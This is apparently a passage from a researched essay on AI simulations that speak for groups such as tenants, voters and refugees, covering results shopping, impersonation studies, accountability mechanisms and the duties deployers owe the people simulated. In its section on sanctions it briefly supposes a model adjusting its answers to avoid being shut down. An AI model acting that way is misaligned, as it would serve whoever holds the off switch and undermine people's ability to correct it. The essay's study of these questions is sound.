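Some of the words come from the company that built the model. Neuman describes an "alignment-induced consensus", in which training rewards a model for acknowledging every perspective, avoiding offence and recommending compromise. A simulated tenant may therefore sound open to negotiation when many real tenants are furious. The council didn't ask for the milder tone, but it benefits from it, and it presents the words as the tenants' own when it publishes them.

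Neuman recommends looking for the developer's influence by comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with versions from later stages of training. If the simulated tenants are angry in the base model and conciliatory in the finished one, the later training has probably changed them. The base model's portrayal of the tenants also depends on somebody's choice of training text. Deployers who rent a commercial model usually can't get the base version. They could compare several companies' models instead, but this is a weaker check because the companies may all train their models to be polite.

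### Choosing which run to publish

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "results shopping" for repeating a simulation until it gives the preferred answer. Parties have misused human focus groups too, and the researchers mention factions in Britain's Labour Party that used or leaked findings selectively. But repeating a simulation may take minutes instead of the weeks needed to arrange another human focus group.

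Cummins measured how much a researcher can change a simulation's results by choosing the set-up. One experiment used 252 set-ups to simulate the same 85 people, who had completed two psychological questionnaires. The real correlation between their scores on the two was 0.26, but the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher could report that the two attitudes were strongly linked or that people high on one tended to be low on the other, and defend either set-up as reasonable.

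Choosing the set-up that best matches real data doesn't always solve the problem. Cummins split the 85 people in half and found a set-up that came within 0.003 of the real correlation in one half. In the other half, the same set-up gave a correlation of −0.02, when the real one was 0.36. A similar check with 500 people from an election survey went much better, so the failure may be due to the small sample. But small samples are common for the groups that deployers most want to simulate.

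The best evidence of shopping would be a complete log of runs and a plan the deployer filed before the first run. Suppose 40 reasonable set-ups gave estimates of support for demolition between 45 and 70 per cent, with a median of 52, and the council published 68. The 16-point difference from the median would be a rough measure of how much the choice of run had added.

### Presenting the result

Audiences often see only the final figures and can tell little from them about where they came from. In August 2026 a company called Median released invented election polls. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* reports that a political campaign shared one of them and the California Post covered it before anyone exposed it. A researcher could test whether a presentation misleads people by showing it to readers and asking who they think answered the questions.

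Tone isn't a reliable guide either. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took audience questions from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had an early version of ChatGPT answer as the politicians, journalists and others who had appeared on it. A sample of 948 people, chosen to reflect the British population, rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The gap was moderate when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both together. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong person, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

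The participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from what the person had really said, and only about a third to be similar. This similarity had almost no bearing on how authentic an imitation seemed. The ratings clearly didn't measure fidelity, although a different answer isn't necessarily false, since a politician might have made either point on another night. The real speakers said "I think" far more often, and the imitations repeated more of the question's words, but these differences didn't make the imitations seem less authentic. Models have improved greatly since then, so a convincing voice is even weaker evidence of fidelity now. It is weaker still for a simulated tenant, who has no record for viewers to look up as they could a politician's.

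### When parties and governments may simulate people

*Fake Plastic Voters* proposes rules for how political parties use simulated voters. Novelli and colleagues think simulations can help parties compare campaign messages but can't replace real people when parties want to learn how voters form their views in conversation, because simulated participants tend to be agreeable, drift out of character and fail to reflect minority opinions. For comparing messages, the requirements get stricter the more serious a mistake would be.

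| What the party wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Draw up a rough list of messages for internal use | Simulated voters, even ones built from a prompt alone |
| Make limited, reversible choices, such as scheduling | Simulated voters built from real data, preferably corrected with help from real people |
| Pay for advertising or target voters | Simulated voters corrected by real people, then a test on real voters before launch |
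| Learn how voters form their views together | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

The researchers also want parties to keep records of how they designed each simulation, and to separate the team that commissions it from the team that interprets it. They think someone in the party should be able to demand another simulation or a human focus group, and that parties should never present simulated findings to outsiders as public opinion. However accurate the simulations are, the researchers would ban using one of another party's voters to design attacks, and using any simulation to discourage targeted groups from voting or to refine disinformation. The ban on attacks seems too broad, since it could cover truthful criticism of an opponent's record.

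A party that uses simulated voters to choose a slogan still speaks in its own name. But a faction leader who cites the same simulation to tell the party conference that "our voters demand this" is putting words in those voters' mouths. The records and separate teams would make that claim easier to challenge, though the rules mainly protect the party from bad evidence and give the voters it simulates no say in how it portrays them.

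Neuman is hopeful about AI advice but warns about "technocratic ventriloquism" by governments. *Justice After Identity* asks whether a model that has learned from many kinds of people could offer a useful view of what is fair. Neuman would let policymakers use validated simulations to anticipate objections or find people a policy would affect differently. But a government that has a duty to consult a community can't meet it by asking a model what the community would say.

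The words are the deployer's even if the deployer hasn't slanted the simulation. An official who passed on every word of a neutral simulation would still be at fault for calling it a consultation. Publishing the prompts and a log of every run would expose slanting, but wouldn't give the tenants a say.

### The case for borrowed voices

Human spokespeople also choose the words, and as Saward argues, their claims help to shape the groups they speak for. If shaping a group's words were always wrong, much of democratic politics would be wrong too. The American Declaration of Independence, for example, spoke for "the good People of these Colonies", though many colonists were loyal to the king and nobody had consulted enslaved people.

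In *The power of voice*, Frost uses a similar idea to defend some political ventriloquism, thinking of software bots that imitate people. Frost accepts that it should be curbed if it mainly manipulates the gullible, but argues that it can also open politics to new voices, and that simply silencing it would put keeping the peace ahead of change. Frost also holds listeners partly responsible for what they believe. By contrast, Feofanov's *The Synthetic Public* (2026) groups simulated opinion with astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. That comparison is unfair to a deployer who clearly labels the simulation, and the label also gives listeners a chance to take responsibility for what they believe.

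Speaking in someone else's voice does the most good when real people can take over. A campaigner might write an imaginary tenant's complaint, clearly marked as fiction, to show the council what it has never asked about. If real tenants then come forward, they can correct the complaint or replace the campaigner. With the council's simulation, the council would still control the prompt even if tenants packed a meeting.

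### Whether an unwelcome answer could get through

Shaping alone isn't the problem, so a better test is whether the simulation could produce an answer the deployer doesn't want, and whether the audience would hear it.

An experiment could check the first part. On the estate, one team would write instructions for a client who favours demolition, and another for a client who opposes it. Each team would run its simulation twice, once with records from tenants who mostly want to move and once with records from tenants who mostly want to stay. If the results change with the records whichever team wrote the instructions, the simulation is conveying the tenants' views, but if they change with the client instead, the words are the client's.

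Some unwelcome answers aren't enough to show that the words are the group's. The model that confused left and right in Chile would have surprised almost any client, but its error came from an unlabelled scale, not from Chileans' views. A deployer could also add harmless dissent by telling every tenth simulated tenant to complain about noise.

The test can also fail a simulation that should pass. The association of deaf people that commissions a model to answer employers' questions might limit it to answers its members had approved. The model would fail because it couldn't contradict its deployer, but here the deployer is the group, or at least the part of it that the association can speak for. The test is therefore useful only when the deployer and the group might want different things.

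Ask Amina does fairly well on the second part, because Albrecht printed all 20 test answers, including the misses, and the avatar was on a public website. It is less clear that the avatar could have criticised the UN's work in the camp, since much of its material came from UN agencies.

Nothing in Heartland Forward's published results would have been unwelcome to the campaign. The simulated public knew little about maternal mortality, but raising awareness was one of the campaign's aims, and at least two-thirds supported each of the three policies it highlighted. The public may simply agree with the campaign, as the July survey suggests. But even a survey of real people can fail the second part of the test. In July, 13 of the 15 proposals had the support of at least 80 per cent of voters, but Axios didn't say which two fell short.

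## How a represented group could hold an AI to account

A tenant who reads in a council report that tenants accept demolition may want to know where that claim came from. She may also want the council to face some consequence for getting it wrong. Jane Mansbridge treats these as two separate senses of accountability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

### Giving an account and facing a sanction

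An account can be one-way, as when the US Supreme Court publishes its reasons but keeps its deliberations secret. Mansbridge calls this narrative accountability. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask questions and give answers. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides accountability into an explanation, a debate about it, and consequences, and notes that more of one doesn't necessarily bring more of the others. For example, an agency could publish every prompt behind a simulated refugee and still face no consequences if the portrayal turned out to be wrong.

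If an official asks a simulated tenant why it would move, the model will generate a reason, but that reason is also simulated speech. It may have little to do with what caused the answer, and asking again may produce a different reason. Only the people who ran the simulation can give a useful account, which would cover their choices, such as the profiles, the documents, the number of runs and the tests on real tenants.

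Sanctions are a harder problem, because shutting a model down would stop it from misportraying the group but wouldn't punish anyone. Even if a model did adjust its answers to avoid a shutdown, it would adjust them to suit whoever can shut it down, and that is seldom the group.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that accountability always comes after the fact. A presidential veto prevents an action, so they count it as a check, whereas impeachment is a form of accountability. By their definition, asking members to approve a persona before anyone uses it is also a check. Approval may keep a bad persona out of a meeting, but it does nothing about one that goes wrong later because the developer has updated the model or conditions on the estate have changed. A group therefore needs some power both before and after a persona is put to use.

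### Choosing a representative instead of policing one

Many demands for accountability assume what Mansbridge calls the sanctions model, in which representatives' interests conflict with those of the people they represent, who therefore have to watch and punish them. In her selection model, people choose a representative carefully and then mostly leave them alone. Mansbridge (2005) sets two conditions for this model in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*. The representative must have independent reasons for acting as the group wishes, and the group must have good information about those reasons, or about past behaviour that reveals them.

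Part of Mansbridge's case rests on human motivation. In one experiment, people solved puzzles over three sessions, and the experimenter paid some of them during the second. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, the people who had been paid did fewer puzzles than those who had not. Mansbridge thinks that tight control can similarly weaken a good official's wish to do the job well. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, adds that selection is efficient when representatives are hard to monitor and must respond flexibly to decisions nobody can predict.

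The case for this approach is weaker for a model than for a person, even though sanctions don't work on a model. One of the main drawbacks of supervision is that it can dampen a person's enthusiasm, but checking a model's answers against a survey has no such effect. A model's record is also less informative. A politician who has voted with tenants for 20 years probably has a settled commitment to them, but a model's record covers only one version with one prompt. If a city rewrites the prompt, it may in effect replace the representative without telling anyone.

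The selection model works better if the group selects the people who run the simulation. Tenants might trust a housing charity that has fought evictions for decades more than a consultancy that works mainly for landlords. The tenants would still need an easy way to remove the charity, and what Mansbridge calls "a modicum of monitoring and sanctioning". The monitoring needn't be constant. She borrows the political scientists Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's distinction between police patrols, which look for wrongdoing all the time, and fire alarms, which people set off when they come across it. An alarm suits tenants with jobs and children, provided they can see what the simulation has produced about them for officials.

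### Who has to answer

When a simulation misrepresents a group, the developer that built the model, the deployer that set up the simulation and the public body that relied on it can easily blame one another. The public body should answer for it first, because it made the decision that affects the group and relied on a simulation when it could perhaps have asked people. It is also the most likely of the three to have existing obligations to the group.

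The deployer should answer for the profiles, documents and runs it chooses, and the developer for what only it can know or change, such as an update that made simulated tenants more agreeable. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't reasonably answer for every persona its customers invent, but it takes on more of the responsibility if it advertises the model as a replacement for surveys.

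It also matters whom they answer to. Grant and Keohane contrast a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who gave them their power, with a participation model, in which they answer to those affected by what they do. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people its policies affect. Grant and Keohane conclude that such organisations are held to account a good deal, but mostly by powerful states. A consultancy that simulates tenants for a council could be in the same position. The council can demand reports, withhold the fee and refuse to hire it again, which might make the simulation more useful to the council without making it fairer to tenants.

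### Seven mechanisms and who controls them

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability that operate in world politics, where there is no global electorate. Most simulated groups have no electorate of their own either. Applied to a simulation of tenants, the mechanisms might work like this:

| Mechanism | Who would operate it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers at the council or consultancy | Discipline an officer who presented simulated answers as tenants' views |
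| Supervisory | A council committee or a housing regulator | Inspect the records, and restrict or end the use of the simulation |
| Fiscal | Whoever pays for the project | Withhold money until the deployer has tested the simulation on real tenants |
| Legal | Courts, where tenants have a right to consultation or over their data | Overturn a decision, or order the deployer to delete records |
| Market | The consultancy's clients and investors | Take their business or money elsewhere |
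| Peer | Other researchers and polling firms | Rerun the simulation, publish its errors, refuse to work with the firm |
| Public reputational | Tenants, journalists and campaigners | Expose misuse and damage the reputations of those responsible |

The reputational mechanism is the only one tenants operate themselves, though they can start a legal case if the law gives them a claim and they can afford a lawyer. They can also vote, but 900 residents are a small part of a city's electorate. Grant and Keohane left voting off their list because nobody elects global institutions. Refugees in Metche have even less power than the tenants, since they don't elect the UN's officials or buy anything from the company that supplied Amina's face and voice. Grant and Keohane warn that people need power to hold the powerful to account.

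Reputation also restrains some organisations much more than others. In the late 1990s, campaigners embarrassed Nike over its suppliers' sweatshops, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. Nike had a famous brand to protect, but a firm that supplies simulations to consultancies may be unknown to the people it simulates.

Independent experts can correct campaigners as well as companies. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that a disused Shell oil installation contained 5,000 tons of oil. After a media campaign that seriously harmed Shell, Greenpeace admitted that this figure was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. To check a simulated group in a similar way, experts would need access to the simulation's set-up and to real members' answers. Even then, Grant and Keohane argue, information achieves little without agreed standards and someone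 able to impose sanctions.

### A deployer's duties to the people it simulates

Most groups can compel a deployer to do very little, so much depends on what the deployer owes them even when they can't enforce it. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2021) asks when someone may informally represent an oppressed or marginalised group. Such a group can be at its spokesperson's mercy, because it has no formal way to remove them and may have nobody else to speak for it. A deployer whose simulation speaks for such a group has similar power over it.

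She illustrates the danger with a speech that the Black educator Booker T. Washington gave in Atlanta in 1895. He called agitation for social equality "the extremest folly" and promised white Southerners the patient help of his race. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white people were only too willing to reply, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it." A spokesperson who asks for too little can set the starting point for later bargaining. If simulated tenants would agree to leave in return for moving costs, real tenants who ask for a right to return may look greedy.

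Under Salkin's "democracy within" duties, representatives should consult the group's members, accept their criticism, be open about what they are doing, and avoid making the group depend on them. A deployer would have to tell members that the simulation exists, ask their views before and during its use, and give tenants a way to complain without revealing their names to their landlord. Avoiding dependence would probably be the hardest duty for a commercial deployer. Salkin wants representatives to train their own rivals and replacements, so a company that sells simulated tenants would have to help real tenants do without its product.

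Her "justice without" duties concern what representatives say or do for the group in public, and before which audiences. Representatives should use their position to reduce the injustice the group faces, and what this requires depends on the group. For example, someone who represents homeless people may need to avoid alerting the police to where they are. A deployer could break this duty even with a perfectly accurate simulation of tenants, if it revealed to the landlord that many flats housed relatives without immigration papers.

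The two kinds of duty can conflict. In December 1955, during the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King negotiated privately with the city. Salkin imagines that he could have got a favorable deal, but only by agreeing at once, without asking the riders. She generally gives priority to democracy within the group, because oppressed people still have a claim to equal treatment from those who speak for them. She allows exceptions if the group has approved the representative or has other people to speak for it, or in rare emergencies, such as when a deal would protect people from continuing violence.

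Deployers will often claim urgency, because speed is one of the main attractions of simulation. But a deadline a council set for itself isn't an emergency of this kind.

### Consent, correction and withdrawal

Some of these duties could become concrete rights. A group might have the right to approve a persona before anyone uses it, as Albrecht proposed for personas like Amina. Members who approve a persona have seen only a sample of what it may write, so an agency that later starts using it to raise money should ask for their approval again.

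Habermolt already lets individual users edit or withdraw what their agents write, but nobody owns a group persona in the same way. One refugee may object that nobody in the camp talks like the persona, while another recognises herself in it. The deployer can't satisfy both by editing a single voice, though it could present two. Withdrawing an interview is fairly simple if the system looks up passages in a collection, because the deployer can delete the interview from it. If a developer has trained a model on the interview, the developer may have to retrain the model without it. Neither deletion nor retraining informs officials who have already read the old answers, so the right to withdraw should include a duty to notify them.

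Researchers already measure errors for different subgroups, and deployers could publish these error rates for each simulation they sell. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 research papers that used synthetic personas and offers a checklist for making such work more transparent. But an error rate applies only to the set-up that produced it, and *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research reporting that small changes to a prompt particularly affect how models portray marginalised groups. An old error rate may therefore be most misleading about these groups, who have the least power to complain. Deployers should publish each error rate with the exact model and prompt used, and test again when either changes. Someone also needs the authority to stop the simulation if the errors are too large.

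For simulated groups, recording dissent is only a proposal, though courts have long published dissenting judgments beside the majority's. Members who objected to a portrayal could write a short statement, and the deployer would have to show it with every answer rather than in an appendix, which an official in a hurry won't open. The members would need to write the statement themselves, because a model asked for dissent might produce another stereotype.

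### Control of the data

A group that controls the data behind a simulation can refuse to supply more of it. Indigenous organisations have developed this idea furthest. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves belongs to the community as well as to each person in it.

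Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit, has put similar ideas into practice. *Provocation*, by Dalal, Hall and Johnson, describes how Te Hiku Media built its own data storage system and its own models for transcribing the Māori language. Te Hiku Media's licence gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within the consent people have given and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. This is good evidence that a community can own data and tools and set terms for outsiders. It is weaker evidence about group simulation, because a transcription model writes down what people say, while a simulated Māori speaker would say things nobody had said.

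Companies more often consult a community once and keep the results. Dalal and colleagues imagine Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam, who labels photographs so that a company's image generator will depict Vietnamese culture accurately. The company pays her once. She may then have to pay to use the system she improved, and textbook publishers may stop hiring Vietnamese advisers because the publishers can generate the pictures themselves. The case is invented but draws on the researchers' experience of such projects.

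They also think a community should be able to decide that it doesn't want a better model. Queer researchers noticed that voice-cloning tools worked badly for gay speakers, but decided not to improve them because people might use the clones to mock or monitor gay people. A deployer who tries to fix every error could miss that a group might prefer to be hard to simulate.

Owning data gives a group less control over models that have already learned from public text. Tenants can restrict access to their own interviews, but not to 20 years of newspaper stories about estates like theirs. Running their own model would also take money, computing power and skilled staff.

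### Personas that use members' own voices

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built personas from recordings of real people. An AI interviewer talked to 90 people in the United States about their lives and about two policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and whether companies should favour domestic over foreign applicants. Users of the system write their own policy, and GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and predicts, from 0 to 100, how strongly that person would support it. Clicking on someone's avatar plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person's own voice, which the model selected from the interview.

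On average, the predictions matched interviewees' earlier votes on the two policies 82 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of interviewees had voted the same way on each policy, always guessing the majority would have been nearly as accurate. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for those who saw only the spread of predicted support. The first group's policies also acknowledged opposing perspectives more often. One student said it felt like talking to "a person and not an opinion".

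Recorded testimony makes it easier to hold an AI to account, because an interviewee who denies holding a view can point to what she said. But the editing can still mislead, because the model looks for clips that support the position it has predicted. If it wrongly predicts that a shop worker opposes a higher minimum wage, it may pick the clip where she worried about her employer's costs and leave out the rest. Listeners would hear a view she doesn't hold, in her own voice, and would probably find it more convincing than an invented quotation.

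The 82 per cent figure also provides little evidence about the policies the students wrote, because the comparison covered only the two original policies. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed". Ravi and colleagues leave it to future work to ask interviewees how they feel about their portrayal, and say that later versions should give interviewees more control over what they disclose.

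The trial also revealed a possible misuse. Students without the recordings ended with about as much predicted support as students who had them, between 70 and 75 per cent, even though their policies were generally worse. One student described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A council could reword a demolition plan in the same way until it drew fewer simulated objections.

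### A tenants' union sets its conditions

Suppose residents of the estate have formed a tenants' union, and 300 of the 900 have joined. The city wants a model that can voice tenants' concerns to its officers between public meetings, and it asks the union to help. The union would prefer more meetings, but if it refuses, the city may buy a simulation from a consultancy, so the union decides to negotiate.

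The union first has to decide who counts as a tenant. The city's register omits lodgers, grown-up children and people who sublet without permission, all of whom would have to move. The union lets anyone over 16 who lives in a rented flat take part, and it won't give the city their names. Flat owners have different interests, so they can make their own arrangements. The union admits that it can't authorize anything for people who haven't joined, so the city agrees to label every answer "from interviews with residents" and never to write "tenants think".

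Members vote 140 to 50 to allow the model for one year. It may report what residents have said about repairs, rent and moving, but it may not accept or reject an offer. Members who voted against it can keep their own interviews out, and they write a half-page statement explaining why officers should come to the estate instead. The city must show this statement with each of the model's answers.

The city pays for 80 interviews, half with members and half with other residents whom the union picks by lot. The union keeps the recordings and licenses them to the city. When an officer asks a question, the system finds relevant passages, summarises them and plays clips that the speakers have approved, rather than answering in the first person as an invented resident.

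Before the launch, union volunteers ask 150 randomly chosen residents ten questions and compare the answers with the system's summaries. On average, the summaries differ from the survey by 7 percentage points for the whole sample, but by 22 for the 24 Somali speakers in it. With so few Somali speakers, chance alone could throw the survey off by about 20 points on any one question, so the union can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model. The union bars the system from giving figures for Somali speakers, and the city pays an interpreter so they can meet the officers directly.

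Four months later, an officer asks whether residents would move out while the city rebuilds. The system's answer includes a clip of a woman saying, "I'd go tomorrow." She had approved the clip for a question about damp, and in the full interview her next words were "but only if I can come back". She complains to a panel of five residents chosen by lot. The city has 14 days to explain why the system used the clip, and must answer the panel's questions in person. It must then remove the clip and send a correction to everyone who received the answer, including the housing committee. If the committee has already voted, it must discuss the matter again.

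The agreement also includes sanctions. The licence ends if the panel upholds three complaints within six months, or if the city presents an answer as residents' consent even once. The city also forfeits a deposit, which pays for an independent survey of the estate.

The union's leaders might undermine these checks. The chair may want a new flat quickly and discourage complaints that could delay the rebuilding. So any 30 residents, union members or not, can force another vote, and dissenters can send the city their own recordings without the chair's approval. The work could also fall on the same few volunteers, so the city pays panel members as well as interviewees.

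The most serious weakness is that the city could lose the licence and commission another simulation from public data. The union insists on a clause that forbids this for the same subjects, but would need a lawyer to enforce it. A weaker union might not get the clause.

If the year goes well, officers may use the recordings mainly to work out whom to phone. Salkin describes workers who first organise informally and later decide to elect someone to deal with the boss. The tenants could likewise elect three delegates to attend planning meetings, and let the licence expire.

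### Groups without a union

Scattered groups can't bargain like this, and often nobody knows who belongs to them. Because so many rapes go unreported, someone who speaks for survivors can't know whether she has consulted most of them. Salkin therefore asks whether representatives have done their best to consult the members they can reach. Representatives can also consult people close to the group, such as prisoners' families and lawyers, or observe what many members do at once. On the first morning of the Montgomery boycott, King drove around the city to see how many people were still taking the bus.

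A deployer could easily make two telephone calls and claim to have done its best to reach members. One rough test is to compare what it spent on reaching them with what it spent on the model. It also shouldn't count a lack of complaints as approval because, as Salkin points out, marginalisation can keep people silent. People without immigration papers may be unable to meet a deployer safely in advance, and Salkin thinks this strengthens the duty to give them a safe way to object afterwards.

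Consulting a group's best-known organisation can also give a distorted picture of the group. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker criticised the leaders of King's organisation for concentrating on voting and access to public places while ignoring sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare. Salkin sees an advantage in having many informal representatives, since they can express different views and challenge one another. For a scattered group, several small collections of testimony, each controlled by a different organisation, may be better than one official persona, because officials would then have to deal with the disagreements between the collections.

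Consultation also takes time from people who may have little to spare, and several agencies may approach the same few advocates. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, suggests testing draft questions on synthetic participants to catch obvious faults first, which could spare members some badly prepared meetings. The guidance also tells organisations to ask whether a tool leaves human participants with more or less power over decisions about AI. If refugees spend ten hours correcting an avatar's vocabulary and still can't stop an agency from using it, they have done unpaid work for the agency and gained almost no power over its decisions.
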